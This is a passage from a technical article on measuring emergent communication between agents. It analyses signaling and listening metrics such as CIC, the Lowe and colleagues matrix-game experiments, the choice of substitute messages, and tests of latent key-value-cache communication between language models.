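The conditional score can also be zero for a listener that depends entirely on its messages. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example that carries over to the treasure game. Suppose the speaker reports the treasure's side without error, and the listener sees the treasure but does whatever the symbol indicates. When the treasure is on the left, the symbol is always A and the listener always goes left. B never arrives in that situation, so there is nothing to compare and the conditional score is zero. Sending B anyway would make the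 listener go right, and the effect measured this way is 1 bit.

Ay and Polani then change the example so that the log stays the same but the effect shrinks. The new listener follows the symbol when it agrees with what the listener sees, and tosses a coin when the two conflict. If the speaker makes no errors, they never conflict, so logged play cannot distinguish this listener from one that always follows the symbol. Replacing the symbol distinguishes them, because its effect on the new listener is only 0.311 bits.

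| Speaker and listener | IC, bits | $I(m;a_L\mid o_L)$ from the log, bits | Effect of replacing the message, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free reports to a listener that can't see the treasure and follows them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truthful announcements in rounds X and Y, with best replies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports right 80 percent of the time, to a listener that sees the treasure and ignores them | 0.278 | 0 | 0 |
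| Error-free reports to a listener that sees the treasure but follows the symbol anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error-free reports to a listener that tosses a coin if the symbol conflicts with its view | 1 | 0 | 0.311 |

Researchers can design the game to remove some common causes. Hu and Krishnamachari illustrate positive listening with an episode in which one predator finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts a message, and another reverses toward the prey at step 10. They made the second predator blind, so it can't have turned because it saw the prey. It might have been about to turn anyway, and rerunning step 10 with a different message would show whether it was.

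### What has to stay the same

Lowe and colleagues note that holding the listener's context fixed is easy in their matrix games because no round depends on earlier ones. The context is just the payoffs and any other messages sent in that round.

A message's effect is harder to measure when the listener has memory. The agents in Jaques and colleagues' study used an LSTM, a network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. Suppose such a listener decides to go left if it hears A at step 1 and right if it hears B, then ignores everything it hears afterwards, while the speaker keeps repeating its symbol. At step 5 the listener sees only an empty corridor, which looks the same whichever way it has decided to go. Researchers who match moments by this view alone will find that A at step 5 goes with "left" and B with "right", although both the symbol and the action were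 settled at step 1. If they copy the listener's internal state along with its view, and then change the symbol at step 5, they will correctly find that it has no effect at that step. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold both the view and the LSTM state fixed. If other agents are also sending messages, those have to stay the same too.

In many fields, it is hard to know whether the list of variables is complete. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) calls it crucial to hold the correct set of other causes fixed, but leaves finding that set to future work. This is much easier for researchers who train their own agents, because the code specifies every input to the listener's network and they can save each one at every step. Some setups still do not allow perfect control. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) replaced messages with shuffled ones while holding the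 receiver's state and the task fixed as far as its environment allowed. It describes the result as a local effect in one designed game, which does not show that the symbol has a meaning people could interpret.

### One situation or the average

Jaques and colleagues distinguish a counterfactual from an average causal effect. A counterfactual describes how the outcome of one actual situation would have differed if one variable had been different and everything else had stayed the same. An average causal effect describes what changing that variable does in general. In round X of the payoff game, the listener would have played 2 if it had heard "2", which is a counterfactual, but the average effect of hearing "2" over all rounds is zero.

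Their score for a single message in a single situation is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_L\mid m,o_L)\,\big\|\,p(a_L\mid o_L)\,\big],\qquad p(a_L\mid o_L)=\sum_{m'}p(m'\mid o_L)\,p(a_L\mid m',o_L)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the listener's policy after the actual message with its policy averaged over all the messages it might have received.

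Suppose that in some situation the speaker sends B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, and the listener always goes right after B and left after A. Overall, the listener goes right with probability 0.9. Hearing B raises that probability to 1, which scores $\log_2(1/0.9)=0.152$ bits. Hearing A raises the probability of going left from 0.1 to 1, which scores $\log_2(1/0.1)=3.322$ bits. Weighting each score by how often its message occurs gives 0.469 bits, which is the mutual information between message and action in that situation. One-step CIC is therefore an average of these single-message scores, provided that both use the same message probabilities. The single-message scores are useful for finding the moments when a message mattered.

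Calling this "counterfactual" is slightly generous. If the listener's policy is stochastic, a full counterfactual would be the action the listener would have taken given the same random draw. Jaques and colleagues instead compare action probabilities, which is closer to an intervention in one fixed situation. The two are equivalent when the listener's policy is deterministic.

### Messages that arrived earlier

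Holding the listener's memory fixed isolates the effect of the latest message, but the score then doesn't measure the effect of earlier messages stored in that memory. A listener that receives the treasure's location at step 1 and uses it at step 5 would have a one-step CIC of zero at step 5.

Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover all the messages so far. Let $x_t$ be the listener's whole history up to step $t$, including its observations, its actions and the messages it received, and let $x'_t$ be the same history with the messages removed. They define

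$$\mathrm{CIC}(x_t)=H(a_L\mid x'_t)-H(a_L\mid x_t)$$

In words, this is how much more uncertain the listener's next action is to someone who knows everything in its history except the messages.

Estimating CIC requires knowing how the listener would typically act given $x'_t$. A second run of the listener's network uses the same observations and actions but replaces every message with zeros. Its output is trained to predict the action probabilities from the real run, and the best possible prediction is the listener's policy averaged over the messages that could have accompanied that history. The estimate of CIC is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real policy and this message-free one.

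Eccles and colleagues write the entropy difference and the divergence as equal, but the two are equal only on average. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy difference is 0.469 bits whichever symbol arrives, while the divergence is 0.152 bits for B and 3.322 for A. The divergence is therefore the better measure for scoring individual messages. Peters and colleagues give the entropy form in their survey.

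The multi-step score understates a message's influence in two cases. First, because the message-free policy learns only from messages that occurred, the score behaves like the conditional mutual information in the table. If the listener sees the treasure and the speaker always reports it correctly, the observations alone predict what an obedient listener will do, and the score is zero. Second, the history $x'_t$ includes the listener's past actions. Suppose a message sends the collector left down a long corridor. After a few steps, the message-free policy can predict the rest of the walk from the collector's earlier movements, so the score credits the message for the first turn but gives it little credit for the rest of the walk.

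Lowe and colleagues suggested an extension that would measure the effect of one message on many later actions, whereas Eccles and colleagues measure the effect of many earlier messages on one action. The extension would sample a few messages from the speaker's policy, run the game for a limited time after each one, and compare how the agents near the speaker behave. Lowe and colleagues left the details to future work. Running the game forward makes the results noisier, because randomness in the agents' choices and in the environment can make the runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the message.

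### The weights on the message input

Another test for positive listening doesn't require playing any games. A neural network multiplies its inputs by learned weights. Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring the overall size of the weights that connect the incoming message to the first layer of the listener's network. They call this size the message input norm. If it is zero, the message can't affect anything the network does, so positive listening is impossible.

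A norm above zero doesn't prove that an agent is listening. The message might reach a unit in the first layer that the next layer multiplies by zero, or it might change the action probabilities too little to matter. In Lowe and colleagues' agents, the message weights were about as large as the weights on the payoff matrix, even though the messages had almost no effect on behavior. Comparing the two sets of weights is also risky because an input's influence depends on the size of its values as well as its weights.

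The test also has to be applied to the layer where the message enters the network. In Eccles and colleagues' agents, several layers process what the agent sees before the message is added, so the first layer has no message weights. Networks normally start from random weights, so an exact zero is probably rare unless the designer sets it.

Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky nevertheless treat these weights as positive evidence that the listener in their corridor game had become more sensitive to messages, because the weights spread out as its success rate rose above the 50 percent it could achieve without communication. They have better evidence in the CIC they plotted during training and in the success rate itself, which is hard to explain without listening.

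### Different measures with the same name

Papers use the names IC and CIC inconsistently. When describing their environment, Hazra and colleagues (2020) define CIC as $I(m;a_L)$, which is the formula for IC. Elsewhere in the paper, they reward agents for the mutual information between message and action given the listener's view of the grid, which is much closer to what Lowe and colleagues meant by CIC. The difference matters in Hazra and colleagues' game because the target object can appear anywhere, so a message meaning "red square" should send the listener left on one grid and right on another. As with the random payoffs, $I(m;a_L)$ could be close to zero even for a listener that follows every message.

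Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, also in 2020, list IC as a measure of positive signaling and cite Lowe and colleagues for the metric. But Lowe and colleagues class IC as a measure of listening, and its formula contains neither the speaker's observation nor the speaker's action.

*Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides IC by the average entropy of the messages and actions, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls the result "listening consistency". *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) keeps the name IC but computes $I(a_S;a_L)$, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's next action. Its agents have no message channel and can signal only by moving where their teammates can see them. Jaques and colleagues had already defined a version of IC for pairs of actions, as well as the one for symbols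 and actions. A reader comparing results across papers therefore needs to check whether the formula includes a message and whether it computes the score within each situation or from counts pooled over all of them.

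## An experiment in which agents signal and nobody listens

Lowe and colleagues tried several of these measures on their own agents. The agents' messages predicted their next actions, but did so just as well when nobody received the messages, so the predictions did not show that the agents had begun to develop a useful code.

### Matrix games with a channel

Two agents play a series of short rounds. In each round, both see two payoff matrices, one for each agent's rewards. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and sends a symbol back. Both then act at the same time and collect their rewards. Each agent is both a speaker and a listener. Sending a message doesn't affect rewards directly, and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds. Lowe and colleagues saw similar behavior when both agents spoke at once or only one of them spoke.

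The games came in three sizes. The agents had two actions each and four symbols, four actions and six symbols, or eight actions and ten symbols. There were always more symbols than actions, so an agent could use a separate symbol to announce each action. The two agents had different payoffs, so their interests overlapped only partly.

The agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes a choice more likely if it led to a higher reward than expected. Each agent's network had two layers that fed three outputs, or heads. One head chose the action, one chose the message and one estimated the reward. Training lasted 250,000 episodes. Most results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds, but the CIC results use five.

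In the first experiment, the payoffs were the same in every round. Lowe and colleagues tried well-known games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, along with 20 random payoff matrices of each size. Average speaker consistency (SC) never exceeded 0.015. The agents usually each settled on a single action, or cycled through their actions if one agent's gain was the other's loss. This happened even in Battle of the Sexes, where an announcement could help because the players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. Each agent could simply adapt to the other's habits instead.

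They then drew new payoffs for every round, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Now the messages did predict actions:

| Payoff matrix | SC, trained messages | SC, random messages | CI, trained messages | CI, random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.187 | 0.001 | 0.408 | 0.137 |
| 4×4 | 0.476 | 0.008 | 0.369 | 0.057 |
| 8×8 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.021 |

SC here is mutual information in nats. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 0.693 nats, so a score of 0.187 is about 27 percent of the maximum. The scores for random messages in the two smaller games are close to the upward bias expected when estimating mutual information from 1,000 test games.

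The context independence (CI) scores are less impressive than they look. The random scores suggest that the "concepts" were the agent's actions, since a random choice among four symbols with two actions should score about 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If so, the trained agents in the smallest game scored lower than an agent that always sends the same message, which would score 0.5.

Still, most of the evidence suggested that the agents were communicating. The trained agents' messages had lower entropy than random messages, and a plot of two agents' policies showed one of them clearly signaling its next action. It was also plausible that communication would help, because changing payoffs make the other agent's actions harder to predict, so announcing an action could benefit both agents whenever their interests overlap.

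### Scrambling the messages during training

To test this explanation, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent still chose a symbol, but both agents saw a randomly drawn symbol in its place. The researchers then calculated SC from the symbols the agents had chosen, which could not have influenced either agent.

They also trained agents in two other ways. In one, they left the message head untrained, with random weights. In the other, they gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages. The table shows SC in nats, followed by average reward, over the last 10,000 games of training:

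| Training setup | 2×2: SC | Reward | 4×4: SC | Reward | 8×8: SC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 1.43 | 0.510 | 1.63 | 0.541 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 1.42 | 0.487 | 1.60 | 0.597 | 1.13 |
| Untrained message head | 0.171 | 1.39 | 0.428 | 1.65 | 0.686 | 1.07 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 1.41 | 0.124 | 1.58 | 0.020 | 1.12 |

Scrambling the messages had no clear effect on SC. Scrambled messages were of no use to a listener, so usefulness can't explain scores this high. Even untrained message heads produced similar scores, and in the largest game their average was higher than the default's.

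Rewards barely changed either. There is no sign that communication helped, though the margins of error are around 0.1, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Separate networks reduced SC. In the 8×8 game, it was close to the score for random messages, which fits Lowe and colleagues' statement that it "completely disappears". In the 4×4 game, however, it was still 0.124, about a quarter of the default and more than ten times its standard error. This is probably because both networks still receive the same payoff matrices, which can correlate the message with the action even if the networks share no weights.

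### How an untrained message head predicts actions

The shared layers convert the payoffs into a list of numbers, and each head computes weighted sums of those numbers. The action head can choose well only if its sums differ between payoffs that favor action 1 and payoffs that favor action 2, so training makes the shared layers' numbers differ more between these two groups. The message head receives the same numbers, so its sums will probably differ between the groups too, even if its weights are random.

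Suppose the shared layers produce a single number $h$, which is 2 when the agent is about to play action 1 and −2 when it is about to play action 2. An untrained message head happens to give $h$ a weight of 0.5, and it chooses between symbols A and B as follows:

$$p(\mathrm{A}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5h}}$$

The agent sends A with probability 0.73 before action 1 and 0.27 before action 2. If the two actions are equally common, SC is 0.11 nats, although the message head has learned nothing. A weight of −0.5 would swap the symbols and give the same SC. SC would be near zero only if the weight were near zero.

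Lowe and colleagues checked this explanation by examining the activity of the last hidden layer in 100 random 2×2 games. They reduced the activity to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The resulting points clustered by the action the agent would take in the shared network, but not in a separate message network.

This is another back-door path, but it lies inside the speaker. The payoffs determine the activity of the shared layers, which affects both the symbol and the action. The correlation that SC measures is real, and these agents do meet the definition of positive signaling, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they learned to signal because it helped someone.

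### Reading the causal influence scores

Scrambling shows that SC can arise without a listener. To find out whether the agents in the default setup were listening, Lowe and colleagues calculated CIC over 1,000 test games. Their reported values need some care:

| Payoff matrix | Reported minimum | Reported average | Average minus minimum | Games within 2 percent of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
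| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

CIC is defined as mutual information, which is zero when the message makes no difference. The reported minima are instead ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the natural logarithms of the number of symbols. The averages are also too high to be mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. With two actions, that uncertainty is at most 0.693 nats, but the reported average is 1.408.

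Lowe and colleagues describe the minimum as the value when changing the message has no effect, so only the excess over it is meaningful. That excess is 0.022 nats in the smallest game and approximately zero in the largest. Anyone who read the smallest game's 1.408 without subtracting the minimum would conclude that the agents listened closely. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky interpret a CIC of 1.0 as extreme sensitivity to messages, but on the scale in this table an agent that ignored every message would score at least 1.386.

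An excess of 0.022 nats is small. The truthful announcements in the earlier example averaged 0.5 bits with random payoffs, which is about 0.35 nats, or 16 times as much.

The effect is probably not zero, since the reported error is only 0.002. It may also be concentrated in a few games. In 10.7 percent of the 2×2 games, the message had an effect larger than 0.028 nats, which is two percent of 1.386. If the other games contributed nothing, these would average about 0.2 nats each, which is a substantial influence. Under the very loose definition of positive listening, the agents in the smallest game listen a little. The claim that nobody listens is most accurate for the 8×8 game.

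### Why the messages were not worth using

The messages mostly repeated what the payoffs already revealed about the other agent's next action, so the listener lost little information by ignoring them. Lowe and colleagues investigated this with probes, small models trained to predict that action. Some probes used the listener's input, and others used the last hidden layer of the listener's network. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy.

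The design of the game makes this likely. Both agents see both payoff matrices, so a speaker has no private observation to report. Its action depends on those payoffs and some randomness. Announcing that action could still help the agents choose between two good outcomes, but they have much less to communicate than in Treasure Hunt, where only the finder sees the treasure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that signaling can appear without listening, but weak evidence about how often agents fail to listen when messages contain new information.

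Agents can get stuck ignoring the channel, as in Treasure Hunt. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, calls this a babbling equilibrium when the messages carry no information.

The agents' messages in the matrix games carried information, so the agents were not quite babbling. But a speaker that is ignored also has no reward-based reason to remove an accidental correlation. And if the messages only repeat the payoffs, the listener has no reason to start paying attention.

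Conflicting interests may have contributed too. The monograph describes a classic result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to choose an action slightly higher than the receiver would like. If $b$ is the difference between the actions they prefer, the largest number of distinct messages $N$ that an equilibrium can support is the largest whole number satisfying

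$$2bN(N-1)<1$$

Three messages can be informative when $b=0.05$, but none can when $b=0.25$, however large the channel is. The matrix games have a different structure, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But each agent's payoffs are random, so one agent will often want the other to act against the other's interests. The experiment doesn't separate this conflict of interest from redundancy as an explanation.

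### Agents that remember earlier rounds

Lowe and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that could see both agents' actions and messages from the previous five rounds. These agents learned with A2C, an algorithm that here used rewards from several rounds to evaluate each choice, and they valued future as well as immediate rewards.

For the three game sizes, from smallest to largest, the default SC values were 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269. With scrambled messages they were 0.195, 0.127 and 0.208, and with separate networks they were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.000. The correlation again depended on the shared network, not on the messages arriving. These figures alone don't show whether the default agents listened.

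### Which measures count as evidence

Lowe and colleagues summarized their conclusions by judging whether each measure is sufficient or necessary for signaling and for listening. A measure is sufficient if a high score establishes that the behavior is present, and necessary if the score must be high whenever the behavior is present.

| Measure | Sufficient for signaling? | Necessary for signaling? | Sufficient for listening? | Necessary for listening? |
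|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Yes | No | No | No |
| CI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Message entropy | No | No | No | No |
| IC | No | No | Yes | No |
| Message input norm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gain in reward from adding a channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Qualitative analysis of messages | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CIC | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The matrix games directly support the "no" entry for SC as evidence of listening. Several of the "yes" entries are overstated, because a constant message can raise CI, a common cause can raise IC, and a larger network can raise reward.

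The claim that CIC is necessary for listening also fails for the one-step version, which misses messages that a listener acts on only several steps later. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky similarly say that people take in a great deal of information each day but seldom change their immediate behavior because of it. Lowe and colleagues say that the one-step version is enough only for games without repeated rounds, but the table doesn't include this restriction.

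*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, repeats the claim and extends it, describing high CIC as necessary and sufficient for positive listening, "and thus communication". But a listener can act on symbols chosen at random, which carry no information about the speaker. The original table is more accurate here because it lists CIC as insufficient for signaling.

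The entry for qualitative analysis is hard to test because the category is broad. If it means plotting symbols against observations, a speaker can signal without any pattern appearing in the plot. For example, it could encode the treasure's location in whether two successive symbols match, and a plot of either symbol alone would show no pattern.

### How far the result extends

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same false impression could arise whenever an agent's action and message outputs share layers, which is a common design. They don't claim it will happen often. They mainly argue that researchers should know what their measures detect and test whether messages affect behavior.

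Later work has not always followed this advice. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured positive listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages the other agents sent. If the messages and the action had a common cause, the classifier could be accurate even if the agent ignored every message. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) measured listening more coarsely, by reward gain.

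In other experiments, agents clearly depend on what they hear. *Learning to cooperate* (2020) trained a receiver to navigate using messages from five senders. Replacing one sender's message with a random one from the same vocabulary reduced performance by 28 to 88 percent. In *Mastering emergent language*, researchers took over a guide's channel at the point in training when CIC was highest and sent 500 messages of their own. The learner took the action associated with the message 76 percent of the time in one task and 72 percent in another.

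*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) describes a case closer to the matrix games. Two agents had to reach two different goals on a 6×6 grid that both could see in full. Each agent used a single network to produce both its action and a one-bit message. One agent moved up 13.5 percent of the time after receiving a 0 but 4.5 percent after receiving a 1, which Hill and colleagues took as a sign that the messages influenced it. When they replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4 to 88.6 percent. They concluded that the agents were using the messages to coordinate, but the drop is too small to be strong evidence of that, and the difference in movement could largely reflect what both agents saw on the grid.

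The channel may have mattered more when the agents could see less. On a 10×10 grid where each agent saw only objects within two cells, pairs trained with the one-bit channel succeeded 30.8 percent of the time, while pairs trained without it never succeeded.

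## Choosing the message to compare with

Every measure of influence compares the listener's behavior after the real message with its behavior after a substitute, so the result depends partly on the substitute. Hill and colleagues set every message to 0, one of the two symbols their agents normally sent. Random bits, or messages from another episode, might have lowered the success rate by a different amount.

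### Zeros and silence

Lowe and colleagues define positive listening by comparing a message with a vector of zeros. Later in the paper, they warn against setting messages to zero in trained agents. A neural network can fail when its inputs differ from those in training, even if the messages carried no useful information.

A symbol usually enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which symbol it is. A list with no 1 is therefore an input that the listener never received in training. Suppose there are two symbols, and the listener goes right with probability

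$$p(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4x_A+4x_B-2)}}$$

where $x_A$ is 1 if the message is A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $x_B$. This listener goes right with probability 0.88 after either symbol, so it makes no difference what the speaker sends. After a vector of zeros, the probability drops to 0.12. The listener satisfies the formal definition of positive listening only because its default behavior depends on receiving some symbol.

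The same problem arises when language models communicate without text. A language model keeps a key–value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text it has processed. In a system called LatentMAS, one copy of a model passes its cache to another copy, which then answers a question. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, replaced the cache just before the receiving model used it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

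| Model and task | Right cache | Another question's cache | Zeros | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions (MedQA) | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2 | 80.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science (ARC-Challenge) | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, a list that only the sender has read | 100.0 | 11.1 | 1.8 | not tested |

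Each figure covers 500 questions, with three runs for the last row and five for the others. On MedQA, zeroing the cache lowers the score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from a different question lowers it by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The larger drop therefore isn't good evidence that the receiver uses what the sender worked out about the question. With Mistral-Nemo, performance collapses when the cache is zeroed, but which question the cache came from makes no clear difference. On ARC-Challenge, the receiver scores 7.5 points higher with zeros than with the real message.

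Part of the reason may be that zeroing a cache doesn't remove it. The model's attention mechanism, which sets how much the model draws on each position in the text, still gives some weight to positions filled with zeros. Leaving the cache out is a cleaner test for a language model, which normally works without one. But a reinforcement learning agent trained with a channel was never trained without messages unless its designer included silence in training. Even then, comparing a message with silence measures the effect of its content together with the effect of receiving any message.

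### Random symbols

Drawing a symbol at random from the speaker's vocabulary at least gives the listener an input of the usual form. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) does this in a game where one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both receive a reward if it is the better tool for the fruit.

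Their score, Message Effect, compares the listener's next move after the real message with its average over all the symbols, weighted equally:

$$\mathrm{ME}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\pi_L(z\mid o_L,m)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m'}\pi_L(z\mid o_L,m')\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the listener's choice together with its reply, and $|M|$ is the number of symbols. For agents without memory, adding a working channel raised the success rate from 84.8 to 96.9 percent. The effect of the fruit-seeing agent's messages on the other agent rose from 0.133 to 5.0.

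The value of 5.0 is too high for this formula. The real message makes up a tenth of the average, so the score can't exceed log 10 (2.30 nats or 3.32 bits). Bouchacourt and Baroni estimated the average from ten random draws. Those draws would miss the real message about 35 percent of the time, and the score could then be very large. The results are still convincing evidence of a difference between agents with and without a channel, but not of how large it is.

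Random symbols can also be unfamiliar to the listener. Suppose there are five symbols, but the speaker only ever sends A and B. Training has never shaped the listener's response to the other three, so its response to them is arbitrary. A random substitute will be one of those three 60 percent of the time.

Continuous messages make this much worse, because random numbers rarely resemble anything a sender would produce. Cheng and colleagues used random caches with the same mean and spread as real ones, and accuracy still fell to almost zero. This drop shows that the cache affects the receiver's computation, but it is weak evidence that the receiver uses the cache's content.

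### Draws from the speaker's own policy

Weighting each substitute by the probability that the speaker would send it keeps the comparison realistic. Jaques and colleagues do this, as does the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues print for one-step CIC. But the method fails if the speaker is certain what to send. Suppose that $\pi_S(m^*\mid o_S)=1$ for some message $m^*$. Then

$$p(a_L)=\sum_m \pi_S(m\mid o_S)\,\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m)=\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m^*)$$

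$$I(m;a_L)=\sum_{a_L}\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m^*)\,\log\frac{\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m^*)}{p(a_L)}=\sum_{a_L}\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m^*)\,\log 1=0$$

The only substitute for $m^*$ is $m^*$ itself, so the listener's response to other symbols never enters the score.

A speaker that is nearly certain causes nearly the same problem, because the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the message. If the speaker sends one of two symbols with probability 0.99, even a listener that always obeys the message can score at most 0.081 bits. Bouchacourt and Baroni raise this objection using the example of a speaker that almost always sends the same symbol and a listener that repeats whatever it receives. The problem is serious in practice because training often makes a good speaker more certain, so the score can fall as communication improves. Sampling a few messages from the speaker's policy, which Lowe and colleagues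 suggest for longer games, doesn't help, because a deterministic speaker produces the same message every time.

Lowe and colleagues' published results may not have this flaw. Their lowest CIC values were exactly the logarithm of the number of symbols, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among them. In the smallest game that is 1.386 nats, whereas the trained speakers' message entropy averaged 1.116. Their code therefore probably gave every symbol equal weight, which the printed algorithm does not do.

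One fix is to weight symbols by how often the speaker sends them across all episodes. In the two-place treasure game, a speaker that always reports correctly sends A and B equally often overall, so a listener that follows it scores the full 1 bit. Peters and colleagues write the weight as the speaker's probability of sending $m$, but it is unclear whether that probability depends on what the speaker sees in that episode.

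### A learned average

Eccles and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training a message-free policy to approximate the listener's average behavior. This policy also receives zeros in place of a message, but it is trained on them. In the two-place game, when the speaker is perfectly reliable and the listener can't see the treasure, the policy goes to each place half the time. The real message then scores 1 bit, whereas the one-step algorithm as printed gives zero.

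The average policy has to be learned, and any error in it wrongly counts as influence. Suppose a listener ignores its messages and goes right with probability 0.9, but the learned average gives a probability of 0.8. The score is then 0.053 bits, when it should be 0. Such errors are probably largest early in training and in rare situations.

### Real messages from elsewhere

Taking the substitute message from another episode guarantees that the speaker actually sent it. Cheng and colleagues shuffle the caches within each batch so that every question gets another question's cache. This changes only which cache is paired with which question.

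But a message that was informative in one episode can be misleading in another. In the last row of the table, the sender has read a list pairing invented names with invented code words, and the receiver must answer a multiple-choice question about the list without seeing it. When the receiver got a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it was right 24 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. When it got the cache for another question, it was right only 11 percent of the time, and about 64 percent of the time it chose the option that was correct for the other question. Accuracy with the right message was therefore 76 percentage points higher than with an uninformative one and 89 points higher than with a misleading one.

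In games with few symbols, a message from another episode often matches the real one. The two-place game has only two symbols, so replacing a reliable speaker's message with one from a random episode changes nothing half the time and halves the measured effect. Researchers can require the substitute to be different, but in this game it will then always indicate the wrong place.

Comparing with a message that the listener generates itself tests whether a separate speaker was needed. A listener may depend heavily on the messages it receives and still do equally well with its own. It may also be unable to interpret its own messages. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a classifier to identify the fruit from conversations in which one particular agent had seen it. The classifier was right 42 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the agents swapped roles. Each agent had developed its own code,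 although the two had the same design and took both roles in training.

### Splitting an overall effect

In July 2026, Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu published *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, which uses several of these substitutes on LatentMAS. The receiver gets one of four things: no message, the sender's message about another example, a message the receiver has generated itself with a similar amount of computation, or the sender's message about the current example. Zhang and Emu use these settings to define five measures:

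| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Positive signaling | Information in the message about whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | Change in the receiver's predictions between the current message and no message |
| Causal influence of communication | Change in predictions between the current message and another example's |
| Content-attributable gain | Difference in accuracy between the current message and another example's |
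| Self-substitution gap | Difference in accuracy between the current message and the receiver's own |

If $U$ is accuracy, the overall effect of communication splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{other}})$$

This is true by arithmetic, since $U_{\text{other}}$ cancels. The results, in percentage points, show how different the two parts can be:

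| Benchmark and model | Examples × runs | Overall effect | Kept with another example's message | Due to example-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
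| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, receiving a message about a different problem lowers the smaller model's accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovers 5.17 of them. The 95 percent confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two effects nearly cancel, the overall effect is only −1.00 point, which could be misread as evidence that the channel hardly matters.

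Both signs reverse in the larger model, but this is weak evidence because a difference of −2.29 points is fewer than three answers out of 120. Cheng and colleagues used 500 problems and five runs, and found a content effect of +1.52 points for the 4B model and 0.00 for the 8B model. The two studies used different problems and settings, but the results from the larger samples suggest that content helps the smaller model slightly and that the reversal is mostly noise.

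On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, much of the large apparent benefit of communication remains when the message is about a different problem. More than half of the gain remains for the smaller model, and most of it for the larger one. The part due to the message's content is uncertain even for the smaller model, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50 points.

With the 8B model on MATH-500, the sender's message beat one the receiver generated itself by 10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00, but it beat the sender's message about another problem by only 1.88. So the receiver's own message about the right problem was about 8 points worse than a sender's message about the wrong one. It's hard to see why, and with 40 problems the difference could be largely chance.

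Zhang and Emu also found that a large change in the receiver's predictions for its first token did not reliably come with a change in accuracy. A message can therefore strongly influence the receiver without being useful.

### Swapped facts in diffusion language models

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, tested a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts with a masked answer and revises it over several passes. During these passes, the sender compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver takes in while forming its own answer. The researchers trained the parts that write and read these vectors and left the language models unchanged.

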